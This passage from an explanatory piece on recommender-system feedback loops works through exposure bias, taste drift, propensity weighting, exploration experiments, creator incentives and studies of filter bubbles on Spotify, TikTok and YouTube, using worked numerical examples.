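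A feed that sorts by score usually gives the leading category more than its share of past views. A simple model makes exposure proportional to the square of past share. Cookery's share then rises from 0.6 to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69. The last column of the table uses the same rule but reserves 10 per cent of slots for an even mix.

| Turn | Exposure follows past share | Exposure follows its square | Square, with 10% reserved |
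|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| 3 | 60% | 96% | 88% |
| 4 | 60% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Eventually | 60% | 100% | 95% |

The reserved slots keep football from vanishing, but it ends up with little more than the 5 per cent the reserve guarantees. Under the squared rule, the feed would have to reserve at least half its slots to bring the user back to an even split. Under the proportional rule, a 10 per cent reserve is enough, but it closes only a tenth of the remaining gap each turn, so cookery's share is still 51 per cent after 20 turns.

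Dividing views by showings solves the problem. The user watched 300 of 600 cookery videos and 200 of 400 football videos, which is half of each. Ranking models such as X's already do something similar, because they learn from posts people scrolled past as well as posts they acted on.

Watch rates don't help when there are too few showings. Suppose the feed shows someone ten football videos and stops showing the subject if they watch two or fewer. Someone who watches half of all football videos will fall below that cutoff by chance about one time in 18. The feed then collects no more evidence about football, so the error stays. The opposite error tends to correct itself, because a feed that overestimates someone's interest in football will keep showing it and record the skips.

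### A community trained on its own recommendations

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop with 100 artificial users whose tastes never changed. At each step, new items arrived and each user consumed one item, chosen by the user's own rough estimate of its value and by how high the system ranked it. The team compared four common recommendation methods with a random order and with an ideal system based on the users' true tastes.

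In one version, each method trained once, on data from 50 steps without personal recommendations. In the other, it retrained at every step after the tenth, on data its own recommendations had helped create.

The team measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two people who each watched ten videos, five of them the same, score 5/15, or about 0.33. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the team compared each pair's score with their score under the ideal system.

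When the model was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random order made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap grew with each round without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility tended to have become more like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model that uses only a few numbers to describe each user describes them poorly.

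The simulation therefore shows that retraining alone can produce sameness, without any change in taste. It doesn't show how much sameness retraining would produce on a real platform, because the artificial users couldn't close the app and had to consume something at every step, even if nothing appealed to them. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real records and let simulated users ignore the recommendations some of the time. Users grew more alike in the shopping data but hardly at all in the music data.

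Some real users also know about the loop and try to steer it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some readers on TikTok organise to boost authors they think the algorithm suppresses. Such actions make the log a worse record of personal taste, but they can improve recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, mainstream users who engage with a niche item as a group can make the system learn the tastes of a minority it would otherwise overlook. When they simulated such a campaign with real data from the book site Goodreads, recommendations improved for the niche readers, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

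### When the taste itself moves

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analysed the taste loop. They write μ_t(a) for a person's interest in item or category a at time t, and let that interest move each time the feed shows a. In the simplest version,

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b

where k and b describe how the person responds to seeing the item. Suppose b is 0 and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, each showing strengthens the interest, which reaches 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, the person gets bored, and interest falls to 0.35 after ten showings and then towards zero. The same feed can therefore create an obsession or cure one, depending on the person.

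Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started, whether the user comes to hate a subject or becomes fixated on it. Degeneracy is weak if the distance from the starting point, ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, keeps passing every limit but may shrink in between. It is strong if the distance goes to infinity, meaning that it eventually stays above any given limit.

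Weak degeneracy occurs if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. An interest that wandered at random would meet this condition, so weak degeneracy is poor evidence of harm. Strong degeneracy has stricter conditions. Each change in interest must be limited in size, and on average very keen people must become keener and very averse people more averse. This may not hold for most topics, because many people tire of things they see too often.

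If a person's interests reinforce themselves, the recommender affects how fast they change. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user choosing from 100 items, shown five at a time, over 5,000 steps. Every system except random selection soon served almost only the five items that reinforced themselves most. A system that was given the user's exact current interests and always served the top five changed those interests faster than two learning algorithms that explored. Random selection changed them most slowly.

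A more accurate model can therefore make the taste loop worse, even though accuracy fixes the model loop. In the simulation, adding a little noise to the perfect model sped up the drift because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster, while adding a lot of noise slowed it down. The best remedies were constant exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items, so that the feed never had to show the same thing indefinitely.

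These results come from theory and simulation. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a person's interests can't be observed directly, so studying the drift in practice would require a reliable proxy for them. Viewing is a poor proxy, because someone may watch more football when the feed starts offering it without liking it any more than before.

### A campaign to send people to bed

A live experiment shows that one small change can have lasting effects, and that it is hard to tell which loop produced them. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost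 for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75 per cent more at night and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks after the boost ended, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in their feeds was 3.9 per cent larger than in the control group's, and the share of books was 2.4 per cent smaller.

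Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them any, it had too little evidence to correct the estimate until the campaign supplied some. This would be the reverse of the failed football test. They support this explanation by finding that the categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

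That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from changes in the feeds, not from a record of what the model learned. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6 per cent after the campaign, much less than games. The app's ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have seen more games because the feed serves more of them at 3 a.m. Luo and colleagues also consider whether the clips worked as advertisements. Treated users watched a larger fraction of what the feed offered in almost every category, which could mean better matching or a bigger appetite for video.

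The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 18 per cent of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, so the averages imply that a single clip nearly doubled night-time use among people who saw one because of the boost.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Engineers can correct for exposure bias by giving more weight to reactions to items that the feed was unlikely to show. The usual method is inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the probability that the feed shows an item to a user. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives this estimate of how well a new system would do, using the old system's log:

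estimate = (1/N) Σ [π(i|u) / b_ui] × r_ui

N is the number of entries in the log, r_ui is 1 if user u responded to item i and 0 if not, b_ui is the probability that the old system showed the item, and π(i|u) is the probability that the new one would.

In the earlier example, each slot had a 0.6 chance of going to cookery and a 0.4 chance of going to football. Dividing each topic's views by its probability turns 300 cookery views and 200 football views into 500 each. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) explains why this works in general. An item with propensity p enters the log a fraction p of the time, so dividing by p cancels the bias on average.

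*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item 18 per cent of the time and the best 2 per cent, and earns 4 points on average. A new system learns from the old system's log. Without correcting for how often each item was shown, it recommends items in proportion to their value multiplied by their past exposure, so it favours middling items and earns 5.5 points on average. With the correction, it finds the best item and earns 10.

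The correction becomes unreliable when propensities are small. If an item had a one in a thousand chance of appearing, a single accidental click on it counts as a thousand clicks. The problem is worse for methods that evaluate a whole session, because they take the ratio of new to old probability at each step and multiply these ratios together. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses weights of this kind. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the session's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

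Weighting cannot correct for an item that the old system never showed. It also requires accurate propensities, the estimates of each item's chance of being shown. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called evaluating these estimates an open problem for exposure bias. Researchers are still working on it, and *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) takes time into account when estimating propensities. Weighting is harder when a feed sorts strictly by score, because each item's chance of being shown is then either 1 or 0.

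In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could both raise utility and reduce sameness in their simulation. Few studies check whether such remedies last. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy with repeated retraining or on live users. They also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after many rounds.

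### Exploration on live platforms

Exploration means showing users some items of uncertain appeal to learn whether they like them. This provides evidence that weighting can't create. A platform can reserve slots for unfamiliar items or add randomness where its predictions are least certain. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google, tested both approaches on a short-video platform with billions of users in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*.

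An ordinary experiment would have missed much of the benefit, because the ranking soon shows a good video found through exploration in the treated group to the control group as well. The team therefore split both the users and the videos, and each group of users saw only the videos assigned to it. One group's feed reserved slots for videos that were new or had attracted little engagement. Once a video passed a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these slots and had to compete like any other.

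The reserved slots more than doubled the number of videos that got over 100 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed 10,000 rose by 48 per cent, and the number that passed 10 million rose by 54 per cent. The ordinary ranking had evidently missed videos that could become very popular. These figures measure reactions, so they don't show that the videos were accurate or worthwhile.

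Su and colleagues tested whether viewers benefit from a wider choice by hiding a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when more of the catalogue was hidden. They counted users as satisfied based on predicted survey answers, which can be weak evidence. They infer that a wider choice would help, but warn that the gains may level off.

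The second method, Thompson sampling, draws a score for each item at random from the model's range of plausible scores and ranks the items by those draws. It explores less as the model's estimates become more certain. Suppose the model estimates a 50 per cent chance that the user will finish a cookery video, with an uncertainty of one percentage point, and a 45 per cent chance for a football video, with an uncertainty of ten points. If the draws follow bell curves, football ranks first about 31 per cent of the time. Once the feed has shown enough football to reduce its uncertainty to one point, and the estimate is still 45 per cent, football ranks first only about twice in 10,000 draws.

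In a six-week test, users of this version reacted positively to 1.25 per cent more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The change was small, but it came without the loss of engagement that platforms often expect from exploration.

*PIE* (2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch that separated the effect of seeing unfamiliar videos from the effect of training the model on people's reactions to them. Exploration helped users form strong connections with creators, including new ones, but made no significant difference to how much they watched or whether they came back.

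The feedback loop can also make a new system look worse than it is. During a test, most users still have the old system, so it shapes their habits, which videos become popular and much of the training data. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) argues that such tests often favour the old system and may lead a company to reject a useful change. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites a field experiment on a production-scale system which confirmed that training algorithms on each other's data biases the comparison between them.

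### What creators make in response

Creators adjust their content to what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a competition in which each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. In the model, both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers benefit from quality and dislike tricks, and they refuse anything that would leave them worse off than not watching.

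A simple case with invented numbers shows how the competition works. Let engagement be quality plus tricks, and let the viewer's benefit be quality minus tricks. A unit of quality costs the creator 1 and a unit of tricks costs 0.2. Both creators have 6 to spend:

| | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest creator | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

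A feed that ranks by engagement favors videos that combine quality with tricks that raise engagement. Tricks alone would not work, because viewers would refuse the video. If viewers tolerate one unit of tricks for each unit of quality, a video with five units of quality can include five units of tricks, while a video with two can include only two. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together when creators compete for engagement, and they find the same correlation in Twitter data. An engaging feed may therefore contain a lot of well-made content that does its viewers little good.

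Making tricks harder to produce can lower quality. If the resources needed for each unit of tricks rise to 0.5, the rival can produce only four units each of tricks and quality. Engagement is then 8, which still beats the honest creator's 6, but quality has fallen from 5 to 4. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that greater openness about the ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, might improve the average quality of what people watch. X's publication of its weights could have this effect, although the viewer's benefit in the example is zero in both cases.

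Immorlica and colleagues also prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending at random from the videos they would accept. Random selection gives creators no reason to add tricks, though it also gives them little reason to invest in quality. In some cases, once creators have adapted, ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement. But a platform can't always observe quality, so they treat ranking by quality as an ideal.

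In the model, viewers can judge a video before they watch it. Clickbait works because real viewers can't, so real creators can probably succeed with more tricks and less quality than creators in the model can.

On a live platform, Su and colleagues assigned creators, along with their videos, to one of the two groups. The gap between the groups kept widening during the experiment because creators whose new videos got reserved slots went on to make more videos that found an audience.

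## Whether feeds narrow what people see

In simulations of the feedback loop, some feeds end up showing almost nothing but a handful of items. Critics fear that real feeds do much the same, leaving each person in what the writer Eli Pariser called a "filter bubble", a small and shrinking range of content they are likely to agree with. Studies of real platforms have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because "narrower" can mean at least five different things.

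| Meaning | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One person sees few categories | Nine in ten of Ana's videos are about cookery | Her viewing and a list of categories |
| One person sees less variety than before | Ana watched five subjects in January and two in June | Her viewing at two dates |
| One person sees less variety than under another feed | Ana would watch four subjects on a chronological feed | Similar people with different feeds |
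| Everyone converges on the same items | Ana, Ben and Chloe all watch one cookery channel | All users' viewing across the catalogue |
| People see less political variety | Ana gets political videos only from her own side | The political leaning of each item |

If someone watches only a few categories of video, that is weak evidence that the feed has narrowed what they see, because a keen cook might watch mostly cooking videos under any ranking. A drop in the number of categories over time is stronger evidence, but people also settle into their tastes without a feed's influence. To show that a feed causes narrowing, a study has to compare it with an alternative, and the result depends on which alternative it uses, as it does for amplification.

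### How one person's variety can rise while everyone's falls

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each watch six videos a week. Without recommendations, Ana watches only cookery, Ben only football and Chloe only chess. A recommender then leads all three to split their viewing between cookery and football.

| | Cookery | Football | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, before | 0 | 6 | 0 |
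| Chloe, before | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **All three, before** | **6** | **6** | **6** |
| Each person, after | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **All three, after** | **9** | **9** | **0** |

Individual diversity, the variety in one person's consumption, has risen from one subject to two. But nobody watches chess any more, so collective diversity, which is how evenly all users together spread their consumption over the catalogue, has fallen. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

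A recommender can also do the reverse. If all three people began with two videos on each subject and the feed then showed each person only their favourite subject, a different one for each, everyone would see a narrower range while the total for each subject stayed at six.

Many studies measure variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |w_i − w_j| / (2n² w̄)

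Here w_i is the number of times people consumed item i, n is the number of items and w̄ is the average count. G is 0 when every item has the same count, and it approaches 1 when one item out of many accounts for all consumption. A higher Gini means less variety. In the example, the collective Gini rises from 0 to 36 / (2 × 9 × 6) = 0.33, while Ana's own Gini, calculated over all three subjects, falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

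The result changes if the calculation covers only subjects the person has watched. Ana's Gini is then 0 both before the recommender arrives, when she watches one subject, and afterwards, when she divides her time evenly between two. Trying a new subject can even make her viewing look less varied. If she has watched five videos on each of two subjects and then watches one on gardening, her Gini rises from 0 to 0.24.

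### A simulation of shopping and music

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found the diversity paradox in simulated shopping based on Amazon purchases, where recommendations made individual purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products. In a 2026 simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues added music, tracked variety month by month, and concluded that the gain in individual variety was an illusion.

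The shopping data covered 1,021 people and 1,448 products. The music data, from the listening site Last.fm, covered 366 people and 9,254 artists. The team trained eight recommenders on the first months of real records and then simulated two years in 24 monthly rounds. Each simulated user consumed as many items per day as the real person had on that date.

For each item, the simulated user followed the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose unaided. A user who followed the recommender picked from a list of 20 items and was more likely to pick those with higher scores. The team tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, retrained each recommender every month, and ran every combination five times.

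This is how the end of the run changed as adoption rose from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity | Small changes, mostly upwards | Clearly higher with all eight recommenders |
| Collective diversity | Generally lower | Little change |
| Overlap between users' histories | More than doubled with three recommenders | At most about 15% higher |

The results depended heavily on the recommender. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini on Amazon rose from 0.71 to 0.95. When adoption went from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee rose by 36 per cent, while purchases of other products in the team's example fell by up to 86 per cent. The paradox is not inevitable, however. With ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items people often consume together, music listening under full adoption became more varied both individually and collectively.

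A table in the paper's appendix suggests why. In tests before the simulation began, the three recommenders that later concentrated Amazon demand most recommended between 1.7 and 7.5 per cent of the catalogue, while the other five recommended at least 39 per cent. SpectralCF recommended the fewest products, about 25 of 1,448. Shoppers who take every suggestion from so short a list can't spread their purchases widely.

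The monthly results look less favourable to recommenders. The average individual Gini rose throughout the two years at every adoption rate in both datasets. Users with higher adoption started with more varied consumption, but their variety declined along a similar path. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually reduces individual diversity and that the gain from recommendations is temporary.

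The two results are compatible. If the paths are similar, a heavy user of recommendations ends up consuming less variety than they did at the start, but still more than someone who ignored the recommender. That gain was still present in the final month of the run, so "transient" is too strong.

### Why variety fell without recommendations

Simulated users with an adoption rate of 0 never took a recommendation, yet their measured variety fell too, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. The other possible causes are how the simulated users choose and how the team measured variety.

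When a simulated user chooses unaided, 40 per cent of the candidates are items popular with everyone, 40 per cent are the user's own past favourites, and 20 per cent are unfamiliar items picked at random. The program updates the candidates every month, so a user who has bought a lot of coffee will find coffee among them again. This creates a feedback loop even without algorithmic recommendations.

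The program then computes how attractive each candidate is:

V = c_u + G_u × log(1 + s_i) + λ / (1 + s_i) + noise

In this formula, c_u is the user's average number of interactions, G_u is the user's Gini, s_i is the item's popularity among all users, and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. Because c_u is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect which one the user picks. The rest of the formula depends on popularity and chance, so a user's taste for particular items affects the choice only through the list of candidates.

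The formula also creates a feedback loop, because users favor popular items more as their consumption becomes more uneven. Popularity has three times as much influence on a user with a Gini of 0.6 as on one with a Gini of 0.2. Real people may behave this way, but the simulation isn't evidence that they do, because it assumes this behavior.

The measure may account for some of the fall as well. Barlacchi and colleagues compute the individual Gini over the items in a person's history. If each monthly figure includes everything consumed so far, as their definition suggests, the Gini can rise while habits stay the same. Take someone who buys coffee and one new product every month:

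| Months | Times coffee bought | Different products bought | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 13 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 24 | 25 | 0.46 |

This shopper keeps trying new things, yet the Gini still shows a steady loss of variety. It can also show a gain when people haven't tried anything new. Barlacchi and colleagues found that, with SpectralCF on the music data, people had mostly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

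The recommender accounts only for the part of the decline that exceeds the decline at zero adoption. That part appears to be small, since the individual paths were similar at every adoption rate. The simulation gives better evidence of convergence among shoppers. On Amazon, concentration rose faster at first when adoption was higher, so the recommenders evidently added to the concentration that the simulated users would have produced alone.

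### What people play on Spotify

A Gini coefficient also does not measure how alike the items are. Someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often gets the same score as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, use this example to argue for a measure based on embeddings. They used more than 850 million playlists to place songs in a 40-dimensional space where songs that people put on the same playlists are close together.

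For each listener, they computed the average position of everything the person had played, and then the average similarity of the songs to that position:

GS = Σ_j w_j cos(s_j, μ) / Σ_j w_j

Here s_j is the embedding of song j, w_j is the number of plays, μ is the average position, and cos is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. Specialists score higher than generalists. If the two Beatles songs lie at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a listener who plays both equally scores 0.95. If the funk song and the chant lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal plays give a score of 0.71.

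The researchers applied the measure to about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify subscribers in July 2019. Listening was typically much more diverse when people chose the music themselves, through searches and their own collections, than when Spotify chose it for them. People whose tastes broadened over time tended to do so by moving away from Spotify's selections.

These datasets are large, but nobody assigned the listeners to one kind of listening or the other. People may search when they feel curious and turn on a station when they want more of the same. The programmed category includes stations that Spotify builds around a single song, which are meant to be coherent, and playlists that people curate. A runner who asks for an hour of fast dance music would look like someone whose listening the algorithm had narrowed.

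Anderson and colleagues found that generalists, who listen to a wide variety of music, were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify than specialists who played a similar number of songs. This gives the company a reason to care about variety, though it doesn't show that making a specialist's listening more varied would keep that person on the service.

### The podcast experiment

Random assignment deals with the problem that people choose their own kind of listening. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized test on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, everyone's home screen had a row of ten podcasts to try. One group got podcasts that a model had picked based on their music history, and the other got the ten most popular among people of the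 same age group, gender and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9 per cent. To measure individual variety, the team used Shannon entropy over 13 categories:

H = −Σ_c s_c ln s_c

where s_c is the share of a person's listening in category c. Listening to one category gives 0, and an even split between two gives 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 per cent lower in the personalised group. People's mixes of categories also differed more from the group's average mix, by 6.0 per cent. Individuals became narrower and less like one another, the opposite of the diversity paradox.

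The fall in entropy is harder to interpret than the rise in listening. Personalisation brought in many people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever group they were in, and found that entropy fell for them too, by 0.07.

These figures are based on little listening, since people who started because of the personalised row played an average of about 1.5 podcasts each. A podcast can also carry several category tags, so someone who plays only one podcast with two tags gets an entropy of 0.69. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from the model recommending podcasts with fewer tags.

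The experiment also didn't test the feedback loop, because Spotify computed the recommendations beforehand, did not update them, and removed the row once someone had played or followed a podcast. But the effect extended slightly to listening from other parts of the app, which the experiment had not changed. Among people who played podcasts from those parts, entropy was 3.3 per cent lower in the personalised group.

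In an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, recommendations lowered collective diversity but left individual diversity unchanged or raised it, a paradox that Holtz and colleagues did not find. Holtz and colleagues attributed the difference to the algorithm, the setting and the measure, since earlier work had mostly counted sales of individual products instead of categories. The effect also depends on what customers saw before. A popularity list shows similar people the same ten items, so replacing it with personal lists will tend to make people differ more. A store introducing recommendations for the first time has no such list to replace, and if its algorithm favours bestsellers, customers will become more alike.

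### What TikTok users watch in a day and in six months

Watch histories from real users can show whether the variety of videos people see shrinks over time. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected histories from 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. The team used a model that processes images and sound to turn 2.65 million of the videos into embeddings, then sorted these into 100 groups, such as street interviews, pets, and people talking while they cook. In a check of the groups, 22 participants could distinguish between same-group and random pairs of videos 85 per cent of the time.

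On an average day, TikTok showed a person videos from about 52 groups, and the person spent half of their watching time on five of them. About four of those five changed from one day to the next, and over about six months the top five groups took 21 per cent of the typical user's time. The top five groups' daily share of watching time stayed flat over the period, so the viewing histories show no progressive narrowing.

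Masood and colleagues describe this as narrow "micro-bubbles" within a session and diversity over the long term. Part of the contrast would arise by chance. If 332 equally long videos fell at random into 100 equally common groups, the day's five largest groups would hold about 11 per cent of the videos, although any five groups would hold about 5 per cent in the long run. The top five would also change constantly, even if the feed and the person's taste stayed the same. Half of a day's watching is far above 11 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the concentration. However, one long video or a day with little viewing can also push a group to the top.

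The histories have no comparison feed, and many of these users had probably been on TikTok long before the records begin. If the feed had narrowed their viewing in their first month, the records would show only the flat line that followed. The donors were also mostly under 35.

People may value novelty. In a separate ten-minute session on their own feeds, participants rated content quality slightly higher when the mix of videos differed more from their history. These ratings are weak evidence of how people would feel after a month of unfamiliar videos.

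### What automated accounts can and cannot show

Automated accounts start without a history, so they can record the early narrowing that donated data miss. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, used accounts that searched for a topic and watched 25 videos about it. The accounts then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. When the topic was cookery, 44.5 per cent of the 200 videos were about it, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped every video. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5 and 1.5 per cent.

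So a feed can quickly devote a large share of its videos to one subject, even one it rarely shows new users. But more than half of the videos were still about other subjects, even though the account had rejected all of those videos. A person with several interests would give the system less basis for concentrating on one subject. These results fit *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommendations and polarisation, which concludes that the evidence supports narrowed or differentiated exposure better than complete enclosure.

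Such audits also go out of date, so an accurate measurement from 2022 may no longer describe the current feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and could not reproduce many of their results. The variety of recommended videos had increased significantly in three years, possibly because TikTok had begun to explore more.

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test to measure political variety. They ran 323 week-long tests between April and November 2024. Each partisan account played up to 400 videos from one political side on its first day, then up to 1,200 recommended videos over the next six days. Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more content favouring their own side than neutral accounts did.

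The narrowing was uneven, with Republican accounts receiving about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. TikTok showed Democratic accounts videos against their own party at a rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts. The Democratic accounts therefore had the more varied feed by a simple count of sides, but much of that variety consisted of attacks on their own party, which are a poor substitute for hearing the other side's case.

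The slant also grew over the course of the campaign. A feedback loop within each account can't explain this trend, because Ibrahim and colleagues created new accounts every week, and an account opened in October had no history from May. Creators may have posted more partisan videos as the election approached, or other users' tastes may have changed. Within each week, the amount of political content jumped after the first day and then declined, though it stayed above the level for neutral accounts.

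The study classified only the recommendations that came with an English transcript, roughly one in four. Its accounts watched whatever TikTok served them, which real users don't do.

### Do people narrow their own choices?

A feed may look narrow because the person using it has narrow tastes, which is a serious objection to much of the research on YouTube. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, in which recommendations favoured mainstream and neutral channels. *Systematic review*, which examined studies of YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that most didn't take personalisation into account. They followed links from a starting video, which reveals little about what a particular person would see or choose.

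To separate the person from the algorithm, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. The histories came from a panel of American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 people, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. Then they diverged:

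- One account watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- One always took the top recommendation beside the current video.
- One picked at random from the recommendations beside the video.
- One picked at random from the home page.

Accounts that followed the algorithm's recommendations ended up, on average, with less partisan viewing than the real people they were compared with. If the algorithm pushed people towards partisan content, their viewing should have been more partisan. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist news and largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. After people had watched several far-right videos in a row, their own viewing also stayed more partisan than the recommendations.

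YouTube's recommendations respond to a change in viewing habits. In a further test, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from beside the video after 30 to 40 videos. On the home page, the average recommendation became neutral after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not steadily pulling viewers to the extremes in early 2023, when the accounts ran. It is weaker evidence about variety in general, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored the political leaning of each channel, not the range of subjects. If an account went from far-right talk shows to 60 videos about fishing, its viewing would become less partisan and much less varied.

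The comparison also doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. The real viewers had already been using YouTube's recommendations, and YouTube had probably suggested some of the 60 videos that count as their own preference. The study doesn't show how the algorithm behaved before 2019, when YouTube made changes to reduce harmful recommendations.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the recommendations by building a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos from each side of the issue, and the slanted version recommended three from the same side as the video just watched. Three of the four experiments used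 this design, and nearly 9,000 people took part across all four.

Liberals and conservatives watched between 4.1 and 5.3 percentage points more from their own side than they would have by choosing at random. Moving from the balanced to the slanted version raised the share from their own side by 6 points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. By this rough comparison, changing what people were offered narrowed their viewing at least as much as their own preferences did.

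The menu effect would presumably have been smaller if Liu and colleagues had tilted the menu less. People's politics only weakly affected which videos they chose, perhaps because they couldn't always recognise a video's political side from its picture and title. Politics could affect their choices more on a site where they know the channels.

In the experiments, feeds reduced the political variety of what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Most effects on attitudes were too small to detect, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months or occur in a few vulnerable people.

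The objection has less force for music. On Spotify, the same people typically listened much more broadly when they chose for themselves than when they used programmed listening. We would not expect this if their own habits explained the narrowness. The podcast experiment also weakens the objection, because it gave the personalised row to people chosen at random.

Even in music, the effect of recommendations depends on the user, according to *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of streaming published by the service Deezer. The study identified four kinds of users and found that recommendations from algorithms and from human editors could push listening in opposite directions. It also found that popular French radio stations generally repeated songs more than the listeners did but often played less popular artists. A listener who switched from streaming to radio might therefore hear less popular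 artists but more repetition.

An algorithm can change whom people follow, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. What looks like a person's own taste may therefore also be partly a result of earlier feeds.
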